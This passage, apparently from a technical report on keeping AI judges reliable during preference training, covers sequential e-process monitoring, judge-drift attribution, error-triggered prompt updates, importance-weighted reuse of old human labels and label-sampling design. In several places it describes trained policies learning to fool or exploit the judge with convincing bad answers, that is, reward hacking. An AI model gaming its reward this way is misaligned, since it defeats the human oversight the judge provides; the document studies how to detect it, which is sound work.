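Human labels avoid these ambiguities, but repeatedly checking the judge against them makes false alarms likely. Suppose a team labels a new batch of on-policy outputs after every training round and tests whether the judge's false-positive rate has risen. At the conventional 5% threshold, each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. Over n independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after 10 tests, 64% after 20 and 95% after 60.

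Many monitoring systems instead use a rolling window, which drops the oldest observation and repeats the test whenever a new one arrives. Successive windows overlap, so false alarms accumulate more slowly per test, but the system runs far more tests. Li tried this with a z-test, a standard test for a change in an average, on simulated streams of 240 observations each. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In a second set of streams, where the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

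A team could divide the 5% among its planned tests. With 20 tests, each would use a threshold of 0.25%. This controls false alarms, but the team has to decide in advance how many tests it will run, and each test becomes less sensitive. A training run may end early or continue longer than planned, so a method that allows any number of checks is more convenient.

### How an e-process works

An e-process lets a team check the judge after every human label. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The team starts with one unit of imaginary money and places bets that would not make money on average if the claim were true. Steady winnings are therefore evidence that the claim is false.

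Suppose the judge accepted 30% of bad outputs when the team last measured it. The claim to test is that this false-positive rate is still no higher than 0.30. Each time people label an on-policy output as bad, the team checks whether the judge accepted it and multiplies its money by

1 + λ(X − 0.30),

where X is 1 if the judge accepted the output and 0 if it rejected it. The number λ is the size of the bet, which the team has to choose before seeing the result. With λ = 1, an acceptance multiplies the money by 1.7 and a rejection multiplies it by 0.7. If the false-positive rate is still 0.30, the average multiplier is 0.30 × 1.7 + 0.70 × 0.7 = 1, so the team can't expect to gain.

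The team raises an alarm when its money reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate it will tolerate over the whole run. For a 5% rate, the threshold is 20. Here is a run in which the judge has become more lenient.

| Bad output | Judge's verdict | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts | 1.7 | 1.70 |
| 2 | Accepts | 1.7 | 2.89 |
| 3 | Rejects | 0.7 | 2.02 |
| 4 | Accepts | 1.7 | 3.44 |
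| 5 | Accepts | 1.7 | 5.85 |
| 6 | Rejects | 0.7 | 4.09 |
| 7 | Accepts | 1.7 | 6.96 |
| 8 | Accepts | 1.7 | 11.83 |
| 9 | Rejects | 0.7 | 8.28 |
| 10 | Accepts | 1.7 | 14.07 |
| 11 | Accepts | 1.7 | 23.93 |

The alarm comes at the eleventh bad output. The threshold of 20 works because nobody can expect to make money from fair bets, however they decide when to stop. If a gambler who started with one unit had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, stopping there would leave them with more than one unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is called Ville's inequality. It holds however often the team checks, even if the outputs come from different versions of the policy.

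The size of the bet affects how quickly the team gets an alarm. If the false-positive rate has doubled to 0.60, the best constant bet is about 1.4, and the money reaches 20 after roughly 16 bad outputs. If the rate has risen only to 0.40, the best bet is about 0.5, and reaching 20 takes roughly 130 bad outputs. A bet of 1 would be too large in that case, and the team would slowly lose money even though the judge had become worse.

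The team doesn't know how much the rate has changed, so it adjusts its bets as results come in. Li bases each bet on the average of past results, which keeps the bets small while the rate seems unchanged. Losses during this period would delay a later alarm. If the money has fallen from 1 to 0.1 by the time the judge deteriorates, it has to grow by a factor of 200 instead of 20 to raise the alarm.

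### Finding out whether the judge has changed

Li designed a monitoring system for companies that use a strong AI judge to track the quality of a finished product. When the judge's scores fall, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become harsher. Li's system uses one group of e-processes to monitor the product's scores and another to monitor the judge.

The system monitors the judge with a frozen reference set of 200 human-rated items. After every fifth output from the product, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen reference item. Scores and ratings run from 0 to 1, and the system records the judge's score minus the human rating. Before monitoring begins, it averages this gap over the whole set. An e-process then measures the evidence that the gap has moved from that average. Each scoring criterion, such as helpfulness or correctness, has two e-processes, one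 to detect a more lenient judge and one to detect a harsher one. Five criteria require ten e-processes, so Li raises the threshold from 1/α to 10/α to keep the overall false-alarm rate at α.

The system then attributes each alarm by a simple rule.

- If only the product alarm sounds, the system blames the product.
- If only the judge alarm sounds, it blames the judge.
- If both sound, it blames the judge, unless the judge alarm came more than a set number of outputs after the product alarm.

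This waiting period is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, which may set off the product alarm before the judge alarm. If both alarms go off within the period, Li blames the judge, because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable, but the product may also have become worse.

Li tested the system on two public datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (responses from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts). Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, and the judge changed after the first 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. In another, the model stayed the same but its grading prompt became stricter.

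| Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New model version detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt correctly attributed to the judge (waiting period of 300 outputs) | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, e-process | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The system never attributed the change in judge version to the product, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the new version was more lenient and the product alarm responds only to falling scores. The stricter prompt tests attribution better because it lowered the product's scores. The system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 10 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs with a waiting period of 300 outputs, and in 29 of 120 with a waiting period of 50.

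Detection was fairly slow. On HelpSteer2, the typical alarm came 498 outputs after the version change, by which time the judge had re-scored about 100 reference items. The system did much worse with a smaller reference set of 50 items and one re-scoring every 20 outputs, catching the version change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

The e-processes also track only the average gap, so they can miss changes in individual scores that cancel out. On HelpSteer2, the old and new versions' average correctness scores differed by only 0.008, but the two versions gave the same score on 70% of items. A team that suspects that the judge has changed versions can avoid both this problem and the delay by re-scoring the whole reference set at once, which takes 200 judge calls, and comparing the old and new verdicts item by item.

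### Problems confined to one topic

The part of Li's system that monitors the product also shows how an average can hide a problem in one type of request. A cheap judge scored every output, and the strong judge scored a sample. The system combined their scores with prediction-powered inference (PPI), which uses the strong judge's scores to correct the average error in the cheap judge's scores. Li then simulated a drop in helpfulness that affected only creative-writing requests and that the cheap judge couldn't detect.

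A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall in the judge's reliability, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of outputs. A stratified monitor, which ran a separate e-process for each combination of topic and criterion, detected the same fall in about half the runs at 20% and nearly three-quarters at 30%. When the fall was severe and the strong judge scored 20% of outputs, the pooled monitor failed to detect it in 68% of runs, compared with 12% for the stratified monitor.

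If quality falls by 0.24 in one of six equally common topics, the overall average falls by only 0.04. Li's monitor triggers only when the fall exceeds 0.05, to allow for errors in the starting measurement, so it would never detect this fall from the overall average.

Stratifying requires a higher alarm threshold, because every extra e-process is another chance of a false alarm. With six topics and five criteria, Li had 30 e-processes and needed a threshold of 300 for an overall false-alarm rate of 10%, whereas a single e-process would need only 10. Since the money grows by multiplication, reaching 300 takes about two and a half times as much evidence as reaching 10, and that evidence has to come from one topic. At a 10% sampling rate, even the stratified monitor missed the mild fall in 98% of runs.

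The only human ratings in this comparison were those in the frozen reference set, and the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined what counted as a fall in quality. The results therefore show that stratification helps find local changes in a strong judge's scores. The arithmetic would be the same with human labels, but detection might take longer because people disagree with each other more than a single model disagrees with itself.

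### What this means for a training run

Li's system can't be used unchanged in preference-based training, because the judge's scores usually rise whether or not quality improves. An alarm for falling scores would miss the kind of failure Zhou observed. The quantity to monitor is the judge's error on outputs from the current policy, and measuring it requires human labels.

The frozen reference set can't measure the judge's error rate on the policy's current outputs, because its items stay the same when the policy changes. Zhou's original judge accepted many more of the wrong answers written after training than of those written before, but its error rates on a frozen set would have stayed the same.

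A team that has both a frozen reference set and fresh labels can combine the results as follows.

| Judge's scores on the frozen reference set | Judge's errors on on-policy outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No sign of a problem so far |
| Unchanged | More frequent | Policy shift, or stricter human standards |
| Changed | Unchanged | Judge change with little effect on current outputs |
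| Changed | More frequent | Judge change, possibly with policy shift as well |

In the second case, the team can relabel some of the frozen items to see whether human standards have changed. In the last case, the team can run the old version of the judge, if it is still available, on the same on-policy outputs. If the old version also makes more errors than before, policy shift is at least part of the cause.

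The effort a team should spend on the frozen set depends on who controls the judge. A judge that runs on the team's own computers, with fixed weights and a fixed prompt, will rarely change by accident, so nearly all the effort should go into on-policy labels. If a vendor hosts the judge, it makes sense to re-score the frozen set before each re-audit.

A newer version of the judge isn't necessarily better. Yang and colleagues tested four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on three sets of response comparisons. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Teams therefore need to measure the judge's accuracy after a vendor's upgrade, just as they do after a judge refresh.

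Stratified monitoring also applies during training. A judge may stay accurate on easy questions while the policy learns to fool it on hard ones, and an overall error rate would hide this if most questions were easy. Grouping questions by difficulty or task type is therefore at least as useful as grouping them by topic. Each group needs its own human labels, which limits how many groups a team can monitor.

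### Letting measured errors trigger an update

Once human labels arrive regularly, a team can update the judge on a fixed schedule or wait until its errors exceed a limit. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *PromptOps*. PromptOps is a system for maintaining prompted judges, with separate components for deciding when to update the judge, which human feedback to use and how to rewrite the prompt.

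The fixed schedule updated the judge at increasing intervals, after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 of a 500-item stream. The alternative trigger started an update when the judge's average error over the most recent 20 or 50 items reached 0.4 or 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The window restarted after each update, so the next update came at least one full window later.

Kleinkop and colleagues tested the triggers on customer-service conversations in German and English, which people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The mix of human scores changed abruptly after item 214. The judge was GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. The triggers were tested with two methods of rewriting the prompt. In GEPA, a language model uses the judge's past mistakes to revise the prompt. In the other method, a stronger model writes several new scoring guides and the system keeps the best. This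 table gives the judge's average error over the whole stream, where lower is better.

| When the judge was updated | GEPA | New scoring guide |
|---|---|---|
| Error of at least 0.4 over 20 items | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Error of at least 0.6 over 20 items | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Error of at least 0.4 over 50 items | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Error of at least 0.6 over 50 items | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |

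The most responsive trigger gave the lowest error with both methods, and seven of the eight error-based settings matched or beat the fixed schedule. The fixed schedule did not update the judge between items 163 and 265, so the first correction came about 50 items after the change. With the scoring-guide method, the most responsive trigger limited the rise in error during this period. By the end of the stream, the triggers had reached similar error.

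The fast trigger may have done better mainly because it updated the judge more often. It could start up to 25 updates in 500 items, compared with six on the fixed schedule. The judge's average error stayed above 0.4 even in the best runs, so the trigger probably fired after many of its 20-item windows, whether or not anything had recently changed. A fixed schedule with an update every 20 items might have done as well. The experiment supports frequent updates after a sudden change, but it doesn't show that triggering them by errors is better than scheduling the same number.

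Frequent updating may also make a judge less accurate, at least temporarily. Before the change, the judge whose scoring guide was rewritten on the fixed schedule was far more accurate than the original, never-updated prompt, but just afterwards it was about 12% less accurate. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the rewritten prompts had become too specialised in the earlier conversations, but note that their experiment doesn't prove this. After further updates, the judge was about 25% more accurate than the original prompt by the end of the stream.

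The set-up also provided an immediate human rating for every item, whereas a training team would have labels for only a small fraction of outputs and might wait days for them. At one label per 100 outputs, a window of 20 labels would cover 2,000 outputs, but Zhou's policy made its judge nearly useless after 512. The set-up also didn't include a policy that was learning to exploit the judge, and each trigger setting had only three runs.

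Like the rolling z-test, a limit on the average error in a rolling window doesn't by itself control the false-alarm rate. An e-process on the same human ratings could replace the limit and give the team a known false-alarm rate, though Kleinkop and colleagues didn't test one.

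## Can old human labels be reweighted instead of collecting new ones?

Old labels can replace new ones only while the policy's outputs stay close to the ones people labelled. The standard statistical method, importance weighting, counts some old outputs more heavily than others so that together they resemble what the policy writes now. This takes little compute, but it breaks down after a fairly small policy shift, and it can't show how the judge treats a kind of answer that is missing from the old outputs. The main experiments on language models use gold judges instead of people.

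### How importance weighting works

Suppose people found 100 bad answers among an old policy's outputs, 80 of them clumsy and 20 fluent. The judge accepted 8 of the clumsy answers and 18 of the fluent ones, so its false-positive rate was 26%. After training, the policy writes clumsy bad answers a quarter as often and fluent ones four times as often. The team therefore counts each clumsy answer as 0.25 and each fluent one as 4. The weighted total is 20 + 80 = 100 bad answers, and the judge accepted 2 + 72 = 74 of them, so its estimated false-positive rate on current outputs is 74%.

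The numbers 0.25 and 4 are importance weights. For a response y, the weight is

w(y) = p_new(y) / p_old(y),

where p_new and p_old are its probabilities under the current and old policies. The method works because multiplying and dividing by p_old changes nothing:

average of f over current outputs = Σ p_new(y) f(y) = Σ p_old(y) w(y) f(y) = average of w × f over old outputs.

The sum covers every possible response to a prompt, and f can be any quantity, such as 1 when the judge makes a mistake and 0 when it doesn't.

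For a labelled comparison between responses a and b, the weight is the product of the two ratios:

w(a, b) = [p_new(a) / p_old(a)] × [p_new(b) / p_old(b)].

If the current policy is three times as likely to write a and half as likely to write b, the pair counts as 1.5.

Reweighting makes the labels less informative, because a few of them now dominate the result. The effective sample size measures this loss:

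effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

With equal weights, the effective sample size equals the number of labels. In the example, it is 100² / 325, or about 31, so the 100 labelled answers give roughly as precise an estimate as 31 new ones would.

### What has to be true

Reweighting requires the probability of each labelled response under both the old policy and the current one, so the team has to keep a copy of the old policy and run the responses through both. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* lists this as a limitation, though it isn't a problem when the labelled responses came from a known policy. Otherwise, the team can estimate the ratio of the two probabilities from samples, but *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) warns that errors in an estimated ratio can add bias and variance.

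Even calculated probabilities can be unreliable. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared a Llama 3.3 70B policy with an identical copy. Every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the number of responses. The paper attributes this to rounding errors and inconsistent results from the company hosting the model. A team that runs its own policy has more control over both.

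The method also assumes that people would still give each output the same label. If annotators have become stricter, as the Chatbot Arena voters did, reweighting reproduces their old standards. If the mix of prompts has changed, the team has to weight for that too.

Finally, the old policy must have been able to write whatever the current policy writes. Language models meet this condition in theory, because they give every response some probability above zero. But a response with a probability of one in a billion almost certainly won't appear among 10,000 labelled examples.

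### How quickly the old labels lose their value

A simple model shows how fast the effective sample size can fall. Suppose the logarithm of the weight follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across old responses, and let D be the KL divergence of the current policy from the old one, in nats per response. The weights must average 1, which fixes the variance of the log-weight at 2D. A pair's log-weight is the sum of two such values, so its variance is 4D. For N labels, the effective sample size is then about

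N × exp(−2D) for single responses, and N × exp(−4D) for pairs.

This table is an illustration of those formulas, not a measurement. It starts with 10,000 labels.

| KL divergence per response (nats) | Effective number of single responses | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,187 | 6,703 |
| 0.5 | 3,679 | 1,353 |
| 1 | 1,353 | 183 |
| 2.5 | 67 | less than 1 |

An effective sample size calculated from real weights can't be less than 1. A value below 1 in the table means a single pair would probably carry most of the weight.

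The formula can be too pessimistic because it depends on the average squared weight, which a few extreme values can inflate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence. For pairs, that is exp(2D), or about 150 pairs at 2.5 nats, 22,000 at 5 nats, and hundreds of millions at 10 nats. These figures are rough, and with normally distributed log-weights at 2.5 nats, the requirement could easily be 20 times higher or lower. So 10,000 pairs might give a usable estimate at 2.5 nats, but probably not at 5.

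How well reweighting works depends on the kind of change as well as its size. In the earlier example, the share of answers ending with a flattering sentence rose from one in ten to all of them, a shift of 2.3 nats. Old answers with the sentence get a weight of 10 and the rest get 0. This leaves about 1,000 useful answers out of 10,000 labelled answers, or about 100 useful pairs out of 10,000 labelled pairs. Under the normal model, only about one pair would remain. Reweighting works fairly well here because the old policy already wrote many answers with the sentence.

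Reweighting fails when the policy learns to do something the old policy almost never did. Suppose the current policy uses a trick in half its answers that the old policy used once in a million. A set of 10,000 old answers almost certainly contains no examples of the trick, so every answer in it gets a weight of about 0.5. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full 10,000, even though the labels cover none of the answers that use the trick. The only warning is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and many programs remove it by dividing the weights by their average before using them.

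Reweighting is harder for long responses because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences multiply. *VESPO* (2026), which studies updating a policy with slightly outdated responses, notes that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with length. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its preliminary experiments often hit a software limit of 20 on the log-weight, which corresponds to a weight of about 485 million.

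### A test on real model outputs

Landesberg and Narayan tested reweighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They weighted responses from Llama 3.3 70B to try to estimate the quality of four other policies: an identical copy, a larger Llama model, the same model with a different system prompt, and a model told to be unhelpful. GPT-5 served as the gold judge and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano as the AI judge.

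For the three policies that differed from the original, the effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the number of responses. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights using the judge's scores, which raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%. But estimates using the smoothed weights ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, about as good as guessing.

They attribute the failure partly to poor overlap. For each new policy, they identified the region containing the most typical 90% of its responses and measured what share of the original model's responses fell inside it. The share was 49% for the changed prompt and only 19% for the larger model. They recommend relying on old responses only when this share is at least 70%, and only the identical copy met that threshold. Errors in the calculated probabilities also contributed, and the experiment can't separate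 the two causes.

Scoring new responses worked much better. Each policy wrote new responses, the AI judge scored them, and a calibration based on GPT-5's labels for the original model converted those scores into estimates of quality. This put 94% of pairs in the right order on average. Writing and scoring new responses costs little compared with human labelling, so a team rarely needs to avoid it.

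But the calibration works only if the judge's errors stay the same on average. The calibrated estimate of the unhelpful policy's quality was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and Landesberg and Narayan could tell only because GPT-5 had also labelled that policy's responses. They recommend checking each new policy with 50 to 200 fresh labels, which amounts to a re-audit. None of these policies had been trained against the judge, so the calibration could be less reliable for a policy in training.

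### Combining old labels with new judge scores

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which corrects many model scores with a small labelled sample, can also use importance weights. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, develop a version for cases where the labelled and unlabelled data differ. They weight each labelled item by the odds that an item like it would be unlabelled. If all the old outputs have labels and none of the current ones do, these odds equal the importance weight times a constant.

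Their method can estimate true-positive and false-positive rates, and in large samples its estimates are at least as precise as those from the reweighted labels alone. To estimate a judge's error rates with it, a team would need a second model to predict the human labels, because the team is testing the judge's own verdicts.

The added predictions don't solve the overlap problem, because the correction still comes from the old labels. Zou and colleagues require the probability of being labelled to stay above a fixed positive minimum for every kind of output. This is much stricter than requiring the old policy to give each response some tiny probability. They tested their estimators on simulated data and wine-quality data, not on a changing language model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of correcting AI judges' scores, leaves this kind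 of shift to future work.

If only the proportion of good outputs changes, the old labels don't need reweighting, because Lee and colleagues' correction already accounts for the change. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this on Arena comparisons by varying the mix of labels in the calibration set. They found that the correction's average bias stayed below 0.007, while their own calibration method was off by as much as 0.14.

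### Retraining a reward model on reweighted labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, describes the most direct attempt to replace new labels during training. They refresh the judge by retraining the reward model on reweighted old labels, so that it fits the current policy's outputs better.

Their argument starts from the fact that no reward model can represent human preferences exactly. It can only approximate them, and the best approximation depends on the outputs it learns from. For example, a reward model might be able to score answers only by length, along a straight line, while people like longer answers up to 100 words and dislike extra length beyond that. If most of the labelled answers are shorter than 100 words, the best line slopes upwards, and millions more labels of the same kind won't change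 it. When the policy starts writing 200-word answers, the model rewards the extra length that people dislike. Giving more weight to the few long answers in the old data would tilt the line downwards.

A model flexible enough to represent human preferences exactly could learn those preferences from enough old labels without any weights. For any other model, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama show that weighted training approaches the model's best fit for current outputs as the number of labels grows. Their upper limit on the error from limited data rises in proportion to the largest possible weight and falls, at best, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight is ten times higher, the same guarantee can therefore require 100 times as many labels.

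In principle, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update. To reduce computation, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama retrain it once per stage of 100,000 training samples, using the original labelled pairs with new weights. They also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and reset the part of the training algorithm that predicts future rewards. Each retraining took 52 minutes on eight graphics processors, including about 10 minutes to calculate the weights. The three-stage run took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary training.

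This table shows how often the trained policy's response beat the dataset's reference response. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, used as the gold judge, labelled the training pairs and scored the results.

| Policy and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
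| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model in both roles, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The improvement is large for summaries and small for chatbots, but no human judged any of these outputs.

### How much did the weights contribute?

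The weights probably explain little of the improvement, because they were almost equal. To limit their variance, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama raised each one to the power of 0.001, a technique called flattening. An exponent of 0 would make all the weights equal. With 0.001, even a pair whose log-weight is 100 nats before flattening gets a weight of only exp(0.1), about 10% above the normal weight of 1. The main experiments also capped the ratio at 10 before flattening. The largest possible weight was therefore 10^0.001, or about 1.002, though a pair could still lose a noticeable share of its influence if the current policy was very unlikely to write it.

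Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama describe this exponent as roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the ratios over a response's tokens. But for their chatbot responses of 106 tokens, that would take an exponent of about 0.009, nine times larger. They also tried other exponents in single runs. The win rates were 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. If stronger weighting caused the gain, win rates should rise with the exponent, at least up to a point, but they show no steady trend.

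Another set of single runs, on summaries with Pythia 1B, tested parts of the method separately.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Resetting the reward predictor and optimiser only | 60.0% |
| Moving the KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

With three stages, moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 percentage points gained, leaving a gap of 4.2 points. With two stages, the remaining gap is 1.1 points. Results in the main experiment varied between runs with a standard deviation of about two or three points, so chance could explain much of the remaining gap.

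The missing comparison is a reward model retrained on the same pairs with equal weights. Retraining might help even without reweighting, because a newly trained model makes somewhat different random errors, which the policy has not yet learned to exploit.

A later paper, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that changing the reference matters by itself. It reports that moving the reference without reweighting led policies to regions where the reward model was more accurate and where small changes to the policy have little effect on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that sharp peaks in the reward are often errors in the reward model, so avoiding them makes the reward more trustworthy. Their theory assumes continuous actions, not text, and doesn't rule out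 errors spread evenly over a wide region.

Other methods try to adapt training without new labels. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) applies weights to methods that train directly on preference pairs, and reports less overoptimisation than with other ways of restraining the policy. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's unlabelled responses and reports faster improvement. Both methods may improve training, but neither measures how often people would disagree with the judge on current outputs.

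### When reweighting can postpone a re-audit

The precision of a re-audit depends on the effective number of bad outputs, because the false-positive rate is estimated from them. The earlier calibration set had 100 bad outputs and a false-positive rate of 0.30. Under the normal model, a shift of 0.1 nats leaves about 82 effective bad outputs and a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, only slightly wider than before. A shift of 1 nat leaves only about 14 and a margin of about 24 points, which is too wide to show whether the judge is still usable.

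Reweighting can therefore briefly postpone a re-audit after a small policy shift. The team should be able to calculate reliable probabilities, and the weights should average close to 1. Most current outputs should also resemble the labelled ones, which the team can check with the 70% threshold or by reading a sample. If the weighted false-positive rate has already risen sharply, there is no reason to postpone the re-audit.

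Reweighting can't postpone a re-audit once the policy has moved several nats, which is common in reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, policies moved tens of nats from their starting point. Reweighting also can't help if human standards have changed or the policy has started writing a new kind of answer. Flattening the weights makes the estimate more stable, but only by moving it back towards the old error rate, which the team already had reason to doubt.

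Even when reweighting fails, the weights show that the old labels no longer cover the current outputs. A team can also calculate the ratio for each current output. A very high ratio marks a response that the old policy would almost never have written, which makes it a good candidate for human labelling.

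## Which outputs should people label?

To measure the judge's reliability, people should label a random sample in which every output had a known chance of selection. To improve the judge, they should label more of the outputs it probably gets wrong. One batch of labels can serve both purposes if the team samples every kind of output and records each output's chance of selection.

The evidence comes from surveys, existing sets of comparisons and tasks with an answer key. None of the studies in this section had people label a policy's outputs during training.

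### Uniform and stratified samples

Uniform sampling gives every current output the same chance of being selected. The team doesn't need a theory about where the judge goes wrong and can reuse the labels to answer questions it thinks of later, but this method finds the judge's mistakes slowly.

In stratified sampling, the team sorts the outputs into groups and draws a random sample from each. The groups can be topics or difficulty levels, as in stratified monitoring, or the judge's own verdicts. Suppose the judge has accepted 9,000 outputs and rejected 1,000. People label 100 from each group and find 20 bad outputs in the accepted sample and 80 in the rejected sample.

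Each label represents 90 outputs in the accepted group but only 10 in the rejected group. The judge has therefore accepted about 20 × 90 = 1,800 bad outputs and rejected about 80 × 10 = 800. Its false-positive rate is about 1,800 / 2,600, or 69%, rather than the 20% calculated from unweighted label counts.

Stratifying by verdict also makes the estimate more precise, because the team already knows how many outputs the judge accepted. In this example the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the false-positive rate in a uniform sample of 200.

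### Giving each output its own chance of selection

Uncertainty-based sampling favours outputs that the judge seems unsure about. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to do this without biasing the result. They estimate an average, such as the share of outputs that people would call good. The judge scores all n outputs, and people label output i with probability πᵢ. The estimate is

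(1/n) × Σ [ fᵢ + ξᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ) / πᵢ ],

where fᵢ is the judge's score, yᵢ is the human label, and ξᵢ is 1 if people labelled the output and 0 if they didn't. For an unlabelled output, the formula simply uses the judge's score. For a labelled one, it adds a correction, which is the difference between the label and the score, divided by the output's chance of selection. An output with a 1 in 4 chance represents four like it, so its correction counts four times. When every output has the same chance, the formula becomes ordinary prediction-powered inference.

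An example with four outputs shows why the division matters. The last two columns give each output's correction, averaged over many repetitions of the sampling.

| Output | Judge's score | Human label | Label minus score | Chance of selection | Average correction, no division | Average correction, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
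| C | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1.00 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2.00 | +0.25 | −1 |

People would call two of the four outputs good, so the true share is 50%. The judge's scores alone give 75%. With the division, the estimate averages (3 − 1) / 4 = 50%. Without it, the average is (3 + 0.25) / 4 = 81%, which is further from the truth than the judge's uncorrected scores.

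The error occurs because the judge was unsure about D, where it was too harsh, and fairly sure about B and C, where it was too lenient. People therefore always saw the harsh mistake but often didn't see the lenient ones. A policy that has learned to write convincing bad answers creates this pattern. Another mistake is to treat the labelled outputs as a random sample and average the corrections over them. Here that gives an average estimate of 104%.

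Division makes the estimate right on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. If people happen to label B, C and D, the formula gives (3 − 4 − 2 + 1) / 4, or −50%. Large samples smooth out most of these swings. How well they do so depends on the variance of the estimate, which Zrnic and Candès calculate as

(1/n) × { Var(y) + average of [ (y − f)² × (1/π − 1) ] }.

An output adds a lot to the variance if the judge is badly wrong about it and it is unlikely to be selected. The best chance of selection is therefore proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on outputs of that kind, which the team has to estimate because nobody knows it in advance. For a judge that gives a probability p that an output is good, Zrnic and Candès use 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the judge is certain.

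In tests on public opinion, census and protein data, their method needed up to about 80% fewer labels than a conventional estimate. The conventional estimate did not use a model's predictions, so only part of this reduction came from choosing which items to label.

The team can estimate a false-positive rate in the same way, by adding up 1/π over the labelled bad outputs that the judge accepted and dividing by the sum of 1/π over all the labelled bad outputs. The stratified example above is a simple case of this weighting.

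### When the judge is confidently wrong

Uncertainty-based sampling relies on the judge's confidence to show where its errors are. If the judge is overconfident, this method can perform much worse than uniform sampling.

Suppose a judge is unsure about 2,000 of 10,000 outputs and sure about the other 8,000. It is wrong on 30% of the first group and 5% of the second, but its confidence scores suggest that it almost never errs on the second. The team can collect 1,000 labels. This table compares four ways to allocate them, using the variance formula. The last column gives the effective sample size, which here means the number of uniformly drawn labels that would give an equally precise estimate.

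| Method | Chance of selection, judge unsure | Chance of selection, judge sure | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Judge's confidence | 48% | 0.5% | 123 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 29% | 5.25% | 1,032 |
| True error sizes | 19% | 7.8% | 1,202 |

Using the judge's confidence to choose which outputs to label wastes nearly 90% of the budget. The judge makes 400 mistakes among the outputs it is sure about, and on average people label only two of them. Each of those counts 200 times in the estimate, so the estimate varies widely depending on whether people find one, two or three. Mixing in uniform sampling removes the problem because no output's chance of selection can fall below half the uniform rate. Even perfect knowledge of the judge's errors would improve on uniform sampling by only 20% in this example.

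In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found the same problem in real data. They estimated approval of a presidential candidate from survey responses, using a prediction model trained on few examples. Active sampling gave a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling, and its results varied much more.

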